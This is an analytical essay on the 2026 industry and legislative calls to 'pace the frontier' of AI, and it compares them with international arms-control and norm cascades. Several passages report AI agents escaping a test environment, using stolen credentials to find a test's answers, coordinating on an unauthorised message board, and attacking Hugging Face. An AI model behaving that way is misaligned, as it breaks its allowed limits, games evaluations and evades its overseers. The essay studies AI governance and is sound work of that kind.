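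The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, combined the two positions by asking for the tools Anthropic wanted and addressing the request to the US government, which suited OpenAI's view of who should decide. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

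Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, Anthropic more strongly. Anthropic said it supported the letter and noted that its chief executive had signed it. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that when a reporter asked Altman the next day about talks with the White House on deceleration, he replied, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", and spoke instead of a need to pace AI.

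A launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them (24 percent) anonymous. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives totals of 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by August 2. About 86 percent of the signatures it had after five days were therefore there on the first day. Most of these people probably decided to sign while the organisers were collecting names privately, so the public totals cannot show whether signers were following one another.

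A smaller share of signers were anonymous in July than in February, which suggests that people felt safer signing. The February letter urged two employers to refuse a powerful customer. The July letter asked nothing of the employers, and several of their most senior people signed it.

### Signature shares by company

Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, divided the launch-day signatures by the number of staff that LinkedIn listed for each company:

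| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The percentage for Google depends heavily on which employees are counted. The signers included people outside DeepMind, such as staff in Google's cloud business, but the staff total used is close to the size of DeepMind alone. Dividing by all of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees gives 0.1 percent. The staff totals also include salespeople and recruiters. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4 percent of the best-known names signed.

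Anthropic would probably still come first on any reasonable count, but this does not show that its staff were three times as worried as OpenAI's. Anthropic had published a similar position in June, and its chief executive signed too, so an employee risked little by signing. As with Granovetter's two crowds, groups with similar opinions may act in very different numbers.

Meta's 62 signatures on launch day may be more informative. The signers included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, although the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly disagreed with the push for pacing. Semafor reported that, around the same time, Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and expressed surprise at how much of the debate was "filled with doom". Mowshowitz found only SpaceXAI conspicuously absent from the list.

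Signers also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

### How much a letter should ask for

*Pacing the Frontier* did not ask any company to slow down. Mowshowitz attributes its long list of signers to three choices. It separated preparing to intervene from intervening, used "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and did not specify how bad the danger might be. People could sign it even if they thought a slowdown was premature or doubted that AI might kill everyone. He judged that a stronger letter would have lost signers and that only a weaker one could have gained more.

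Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter was progress but too soft. Its opening line says that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". According to Soares, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 percent or above 90 percent, and a bridge whose engineers disagreed in that way would close immediately. He also thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models hacking companies, while many signers meant machines that escape control and replace humanity. He considered "security measures" and "oversight" almost useless against AI that improves itself.

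Soares suggested asking for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". The letter already said that society "may need" an option, and he argued that this wording protected cautious signers enough that the rest of the sentence could be bold.

Mowshowitz agreed that this version was better and that people should be willing to sign it, but he believed the word "stop" would have lost many signers. He defended the vagueness about risks as deliberate. Soares read the phrase about "work already underway" as an attempt to look in control, while Mowshowitz explained it as a way of presenting the request to the White House as an extension of its existing policy.

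They disagree mainly about how many signatures a bolder text would have lost, and nobody seems to have measured this. The organisers could have shown two drafts to randomly chosen staff and counted how many agreed to sign each.

Vagueness also makes the list less useful to readers. The same signature might come from someone who wanted research on verification or someone who expected a catastrophe within years. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher on the July list, resigned six weeks later and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. A legislator reading the list in July could not have distinguished his view from Sawyer's.

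At launch, only 70 of the letter's 1,134 signers had explained themselves in a public comment on its website. A letter could instead have one mild request that everyone signs, followed by stronger ones that each signer may tick. This would keep the long list of signers and show how many wanted more than the mild request. But a low count for the strongest request could hurt the campaign, as any short list can.

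A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter doubted that the wording mattered much. The reader argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on the signers' own managers, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him, and that the US government has much less to fear from a walkout at an AI company. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied in effect that officials do not know which issues matter, so a credible public signal gives them cover to act.

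### The lawmakers and the resignation

On September 3, five state legislators went further and called on all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would verify compliance. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace laws.

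Company staff had asked government to prepare the tools for a slowdown, and legislators were now asking the companies to start without government. If each side waits for the other, neither will begin. The two requests are compatible, however, because state legislators cannot arrange an international agreement, and companies that wanted to start could at least have agreed on common testing rules.

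The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* linked the statement to new reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and to the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cyber abilities. Some leading staff were also becoming more outspoken. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on September 7. Pachocki thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was defence against other AI, but called racing ahead "at all costs" absurd.

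Coxon resigned the next day. He was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in a seven-post thread on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had given up money and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

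Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

### What the view counts show

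Coxon's thread had over 115 million views by the day after he posted it and 169 million by September 13. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", which he gave when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million in 48 hours.

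Coxon's thread had over 100 times as many views after one day as Sharma's post had after two, a gap too wide for differences in timing to explain. Seniority does not explain it either, because Leike and others who had given similar warnings were better known. Neither the message nor the messenger's rank therefore seems to have determined how far the warning spread.

Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more receptive. Polls show that opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned, and by September two polls found at least 71 percent opposed to a local data centre. People who already resented the industry over electricity prices may have been quicker to share an accusation against it. But chance could also have played a large part, as it did in Watts's simulated cascades, and three resignations are too few to distinguish between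 these explanations.

A better comparison would use every public warning by AI staff since 2023, including those nobody noticed, and record who shared each one in its first hour. If the audience had changed, ordinary warnings from the summer of 2026 should have spread further than those from 2024, but if Coxon was just lucky, only his should have spread unusually far.

The view count also overstates how many people agreed. Lichtenberg treats the total as "over 100 million accounts", but one person can view a post several times, and many people who saw the thread may have thought it was absurd. Some of the political reaction was new. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, though, was already pushing for a pause before Coxon posted anything.

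### September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's thread. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was his fear that, within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

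Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer admits a team from an evaluation group such as METR. Besides checking safety practices, the team reports incidents and helps assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic, which committed to this alone, called on governments to require it of other developers.
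2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Three rivals responded within nine hours. Berkowitz recorded the times, and Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, quoted Altman's post more fully.

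| Eastern time | Speaker | Wording | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace" of improving AI models | Embedded evaluators |
| 11 a.m. | Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators: "we will do the same" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward", but "the details need working through" | None |

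Berkowitz wrote that industry moguls had "vowed to limit themselves", which overstates what they said. Nobody promised to train a model more slowly. Musk did not specify which of Amodei's many claims he agreed with, and Hassabis approved only of a general direction. Of the three, only Altman matched a commitment, which was to admit inspectors.

Altman copied the step on evaluators within hours, while slowing down received only endorsements. This fits the suggestion that the companies are playing a tipping game over evaluators and Barrett's game over speed.

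### Who moved first and who stayed out

The order in which the four people spoke does not show that they had thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, because any four people who speak in turn fit those numbers. The order may reflect only when each of them read the essay. Earlier statements are better evidence of what each person would have said without the others.

Altman had already said on a podcast after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but his commitment on evaluators was new. A Google scientist's comment on the July letter had already named Hassabis among the leaders who supported being able to slow down. By mid-July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on the outline of regulation.

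Musk's three-word endorsement surprised people more, and unexpected endorsements give observers the most information. But it was a smaller change of position than it appeared. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, and in July 2026 he publicly backed a framework for governing frontier models that Hassabis had proposed, as did Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. He also suggested that rival laboratories review one another's models before release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. His endorsement still made it harder to dismiss pacing as a cause supported only by Anthropic's friends.

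Meta was the most prominent American developer whose chief executive did not join. Berkowitz also noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. The most important refusal came from Donald Trump, who called the idea a "sick conspiracy" on September 14. The July letter and Amodei's second step both depend on the US government, so the president's opposition hurts them more than another chief executive's support would help. Grech observed on September 17 that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended pacing since Trump attacked it.

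### A cascade or a common cause

The four statements were clearly connected. If Musk, Altman and Hassabis had each been certain to endorse pacing within a 50-day period and had picked the day at random, the chance of all three picking the day of Amodei's essay would have been 1 in 125,000. But this shows only that the essay determined when they spoke. They may have held the same views for weeks and used the essay as an occasion to express them.

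OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The staff letter followed a week later, and Amodei and the state legislators both cited the incident. The statements could therefore be another case of Weber's umbrellas, in which people respond to the same event rather than to one another.

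The July 21 disclosure of the break-in cannot have started the sequence, because Anthropic had called for an option to pause almost seven weeks earlier. The organisers of the July letter probably also began before the disclosure, because many people and companies had to agree on the text. Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, although one might expect OpenAI's staff, who were closest to the break-in, to have signed at the highest rate if it had been the main reason for signing. Zuckerberg and the Chinese developers heard the same news and did not endorse pacing.

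The break-in made many people more willing to speak. Mowshowitz wrote that before the break-in he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, but that he now thought the industry was at or near a critical point. Details kept emerging, and his *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes growing alarm at the news that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board. Such news can lower many people's thresholds for speaking at once and start a cascade, so the statements may reflect both the news and a cascade.

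Word choice is better evidence that people were following one another. In June, Anthropic wrote of slowing or pausing. The July letter used "pace", as did the legislators, Amodei and Altman in September. A break-in alone would not lead so many people to the same verb, so the word seems to have spread from one statement to the next.

When Berkowitz wrote, the midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. That motive could explain why the executives endorsed something much milder than the ban Sanders wanted, and why they did so within days of Coxon's thread. It does not explain Anthropic's call in June, when the pressure was lower. It also fits poorly with Amodei's request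 that governments require evaluators, though a company might want a rule it already meets.

Commercial motives are harder to test because they can explain almost any position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, so a slower race could protect its lead. A company that is behind may also welcome a slowdown if it hopes to catch up, or oppose one if it expects the leader to write the rules. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on ever-larger models may not be the best sales pitch. That would give several companies a reason to slow down at once, whatever they thought of the danger.

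The July letter was partly coordinated in private, since organisers collected names before publishing it and OpenAI worked on the text. There is less evidence of private coordination on September 12. Altman said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He gave the interview on the Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared, and it came out on the Saturday. He may have known what Amodei was about to publish, or he may have reached a similar view independently.

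The replies do not look like a planned joint statement, since they came hours apart, in different words, and Hassabis said that the details were unsettled. Antitrust law also gave the companies a reason not to agree privately on how fast to develop AI. None of this rules out private contact beforehand. Dated drafts or messages could show whether the other three had seen the essay before Saturday morning, but no such records are public.

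## Government norms, arms treaties and AI declarations

The staff letter of July 2026 and Amodei's essay both relied on governments to arrange a slowdown that companies could not arrange alone. Governments have been agreeing to limit dangerous technologies for much longer than AI companies have, and they publish who signed, who voted and who refused. Some of these records cover enough decades to show which kinds of support lasted.

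### How a norm spreads among states

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, begin by persuading a few governments to adopt a new standard. If enough do, the norm cascades as early adopters press the rest to follow. Eventually people take it for granted, as most now do with women's right to vote.

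Governments that join during the cascade may care little about the issue. They want to look legitimate to their own citizens, who judge them partly by comparison with other countries. They also want to fit in with those countries, and their leaders want to be well regarded.

Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. Between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930, only 20 countries gave women the vote, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. Some 48 more followed in the next 20 years, including countries with no domestic campaign. Those countries are better evidence of a cascade than the faster pace, which is weak evidence on its own because many new countries became independent in those decades.

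Finnemore and Sikkink suggest two conditions for a norm to reach a tipping point. About a third of all states must usually have adopted it, or about 65 of the 193 members of the United Nations (UN) today, and the adopters must include some critical states, without which the norm would fail to achieve its purpose. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

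The one-third figure describes a few past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict tipping. The condition about critical states can become circular, because if a norm stalls, a theorist can always find an important state that stayed out and call it critical. A fair test has to name the critical states beforehand.

A norm can exist even when states don't follow it. The United States kept its landmines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat that explanation as evidence that a norm existed. A norm against racing to build dangerous AI could likewise exist while every developer raced.

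Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument that the most successful norms protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and involve a short chain from cause to effect. This may explain why the campaign for women's suffrage spread while a temperance campaign by many of the same people never reached a tipping point. A norm against weapons that choose their own human targets fits this description well, but a norm against training runs that might contribute to a catastrophe years later does not, which puts AI restraint at a disadvantage.

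### Landmines

In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that operates by consensus, agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited governments to sign a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, about a third of the world's states. France and Britain, which both produced mines, joined them in the middle of the year. More than 120 states signed in December. Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 and mistakenly call these signatures ratifications. The treaty reached the 40 ratifications it needed in September 1998 and entered into force the following March.

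Support for the landmine ban doubled in seven months, as the theory predicts, though the signing ceremony exaggerated the jump because many governments acted on the same day. The United States stayed out after the other negotiators refused its request for an exception for Korea. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. The cascade of endorsements did lead to restraint, at least among the states that joined, which went on to destroy more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

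In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which had been using mines heavily in Ukraine. The treaty does not let a state withdraw during a war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead.

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. This looks like a small cascade in reverse, since leaving is less embarrassing when others leave too. But all five countries faced the same threat and might have left without one another's example. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

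The five states that decided in 2025 to leave the Mine Ban Treaty (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) had all joined between 2003 and 2012, years after the original cascade. States that join mainly to conform may be the first to leave when restraint becomes harder. Geography could also explain the pattern, because a state next to Russia has reason to join late and leave early. The treaty still has about 160 members, so it is nowhere near collapse by membership count. But that count gives a country with no hostile neighbour the same weight as Finland, though the ban is a much greater burden for Finland.

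### Nuclear weapons

The campaign against nuclear weapons began with statements that bound nobody. In May 2012, 16 states issued a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, and successive versions drew more support:

| Date | States joining the statement | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 16 | |
| October 2012 | about 35 | 19 |
| April 2013 | 80 | 45 |
| October 2013 | 125 | 45 |
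| October 2014 | 155 | 30 |
| April 2015 | 159 | 4 |

This is close to the S-shaped curve that the online petitions lacked. Support passed a third of UN members during the winter of 2012–13, when it was growing fastest. Governments are a small, well-connected group and can see which others have joined, and diplomats had months between statements to recruit more.

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and none has joined the treaty. It entered into force in January 2021, and by the autumn of 2025 it had 74 full members, less than half the number that had joined the last statement. Japan, for example, endorsed the statement in 2013 but has not joined the treaty, because it relies on American nuclear weapons for protection.

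Most members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the ban required little new restraint from them. The cascade slowed among states that would have had to give something up. Supporters reply that the ban stigmatises nuclear weapons and gives campaigners a legal standard to cite against banks that finance them. These effects may matter over decades, but no government has given up a warhead because of the ban.

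For AI, the equivalent would be a treaty against superintelligence with 120 member states, none of which has a frontier developer. It would show what most governments think, but every large training run would remain legal where it takes place.

### A treaty that rewarded joining

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, made it costly for countries to stay out. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the treaty when it opened in September 1987. It could enter into force only after at least 11 ratifications from parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. This rule made the critical-state condition part of the treaty, because eleven small countries could not bring it into force. A large consumer that ratified also knew that the treaty would take effect only if other large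 consumers were bound too.

Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later stop exporting to them. Each new member therefore reduced the market left to outsiders. From 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by almost 99 percent.

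It is hard to say how much of this the trade rules achieved, because chemical companies were developing substitutes, relatively few firms made the chemicals, and scientists had just found the Antarctic ozone hole. China and India joined only after the fund existed, which suggests that money mattered at least as much as the threat to their trade. AI companies that hold back have no obvious substitute to sell, and a country that forgoes a powerful model may also give up military strength.

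The entry rule would also work differently for AI. Suppose a treaty took effect once its members held two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. If Parrack is right that the United States has about nine times as much as China, it holds about 90 percent of the two countries' combined total. The treaty could then start without China but not without the United States. American negotiators would want a second condition requiring China to join, which would give each government a veto.

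### The summit declarations

Governments have issued a declaration after each of the four main AI summits, and none of them commits anyone to slow down.

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union (EU) signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

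About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris statement of February 2025, which was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, with far less on catastrophe. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The British government's reason was almost the opposite, that the text did too little on national security and had too little practical detail on global governance.

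Representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles in New Delhi in February 2026, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The declaration emphasises that AI's benefits should be widely shared, and groups its aims under seven pillars, or "Chakras".

The number of signatures roughly tripled while the texts moved away from catastrophic risk. The weaker texts may have lowered governments' thresholds for signing, but the hosts also invited many more countries. Every government at Bletchley signed, so inviting more countries there might have produced more signatures for the stronger text. Britain's refusal to sign in Paris also shows that a vaguer text can lose governments that want a more specific one.

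### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The endorsers of its three documents are easier to compare because each summit was open to a wide range of states. The figures for the first two summits come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and the figures for the third come from the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

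| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | over 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | over 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | no | no |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed during the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, and ten more joined afterwards. The principles they endorsed include human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Some of the principles are qualified, such as the one on sharing information about national oversight, which applies only "where consistent with national security".

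An international commission had made five core recommendations to the summit, but RSIS found only two of them in the document. The document leaves out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. The weak wording probably helped attract France, Britain and Pakistan, the three nuclear-armed states on the Spanish list, but total support still fell by at least 15 states. A weaker text does not guarantee more support when governments are losing interest in the subject.

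The number of endorsers fell between the second and third summits, when the United States dropped out. A superpower's departure does not fully explain the fall, because the number rose between the first and second summits even though China dropped out. More countries may follow Washington than Beijing, but RSIS also blames a long delay before the third summit and quarrels between the United States and Europe over Greenland, Ukraine and technology companies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want limits but do not want to fall behind their adversaries.

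### Votes on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution every year since 2023 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A committee votes on each draft, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The figures in the table come from the United Nations, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

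| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In 2026, 163 states voted for the resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support was near its maximum from the first vote, and the small changes mostly reflect which states were present, so these totals do not show a cascade. In 2024 the count rose by five between the two votes because Botswana, Eswatini, Grenada and two other countries recorded their votes only the second time.

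In 2024, China, India, Israel and Türkiye abstained, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which are all on or near Russia's western side. The Baltic states and Poland also left the landmine treaty and are not on the Spanish list of endorsers. A nearby enemy seems to raise a government's threshold for supporting any limit on weapons, however many other countries have accepted it.

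Support falls quickly when a text affects something a government values. On November 6, 2025, a UN committee voted on two drafts about AI and the military. A general draft on AI's implications for peace and security passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. A draft on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Every nuclear-armed state opposed the nuclear draft or abstained.

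When the general draft reached the full Assembly, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, according to the United Nations. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States had endorsed both earlier REAIM documents, so its vote was a clear change of position. About two months later, it declined to sign at A Coruña.

Agreement on civilian AI is weaker still. In November 2026, another committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU had objected to the draft. Some states that voted no may want strong limits on AI but prefer another forum, so the vote is a poor measure of support for restraint, though it does show that governments cannot yet agree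 on where to discuss it.

### One night in Geneva

The autonomous weapons votes are not binding. Binding rules would require a treaty, which most governments have pursued through the CCW, the body that failed to ban landmines in 1996. In early September 2026 its expert group agreed on a text supported by all 128 member states (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The members met again in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

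By then 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Israel also opposed binding measures (The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recorded how the wording changed during the week:

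| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

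Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The final text has the expert group draft a document in 2027 and 2028, but leaves open whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

A consensus rule is in effect a minimum participation clause set at 100 percent, so a single state that refuses to agree can block any text. The CCW's members avoided this only by weakening the text until the most reluctant state accepted it. The majority gained the formal participation of Russia and the United States but gave up a text that might have restrained either of them.

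### How China answered the calls for pacing

China signed at Bletchley, The Hague and Paris, but not at A Coruña or at either the civilian or the military meeting in Seoul. Its delegate at A Coruña spoke of strengthening exchanges with all countries and contributing to the global governance of military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A report in the state-run Beijing Daily focused on Washington's strategic reasons for refusing. Chinese officials are thus willing to endorse AI governance in general, but this does not predict whether they will sign a particular text.

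In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (June 2026), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai questioned both Anthropic's motives for seeking an option to pause and the practicality of its plan. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on June 1, at a valuation of $965 billion, and published its essay calling for the option three days later. Its chief executive had not signed the 2023 pause letter. The researchers also noted that Anthropic's two limits on military use, which cover mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect Americans, and they cited a report that the company had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency plan offensive cyber operations.

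A Chinese official has reason to take the last point seriously. A company that asks China to slow down while helping an American spy agency attack foreign networks is a poor messenger. But a verified pause by both countries might still be in China's interest, even if Anthropic is insincere.

The Fudan researchers' more important objections are practical. Like Anthropic, they think companies could hide training runs from inspectors. Eight US technology firms also agreed in May to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which makes American work even harder to inspect. Negotiating a pause might take longer than building several generations of models. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would also remain outside any agreement.

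The objection about start-ups is the weakest, because few of them can afford to train a frontier model, and a pause could be limited to the largest training runs. The objection about secrecy is much stronger. The analysis concludes that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, but much of its argument is about trust and verification. These matter to a government that might slow down if it could be sure its rival would too, as in an assurance problem, but not to one that would race regardless.

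The researchers wrote before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before Amodei's September essay. China's commerce ministry attacked that essay, but Amodei had combined his proposed slowdown with a request to keep powerful chips from China. The ministry could therefore object to the package without rejecting a slowdown. A better test of Beijing's position would be its reply to a proposal that bound both countries equally and left out chip exports.

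### Whether middle powers can start a cascade

Middle powers are states with considerable influence but less strength than the United States or China. Several norms started with middle powers or smaller countries. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, and the United States and Britain followed 10 to 20 years later. Canada led the landmine ban.

The political scientist Margarita Petrova goes further, arguing that some norms take off *because* great powers oppose them. Her cases are the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China all opposed. Leading states and campaign groups engineered those cascades. Opposition could have helped in the landmine case. Negotiators lost the United States when they refused the exception it wanted for Korea, but they kept a short, clear rule, and clear rules spread more easily.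 In Geneva, the majority lost its rule while trying to keep Russia and the United States in.

This evidence shows who can start a cascade, while the critical-state condition concerns what the cascade can accomplish. Landmines are cheap and dozens of countries had them, so a ban among middle powers removed tens of millions of mines. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a ban that none of them joined has removed no warheads. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, because the leading developers are nearly all in the United States and China. If Ghana or Ireland promised to train no superintelligence, they would give up nothing and no developer would slow down.

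Some middle powers control technology that the leading AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI processors use. By Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, the Netherlands and South Korea could be critical states for AI restraint, although neither has a leading frontier developer. They also started the REAIM summits, and both endorsed the 2026 document after Washington had declined to.

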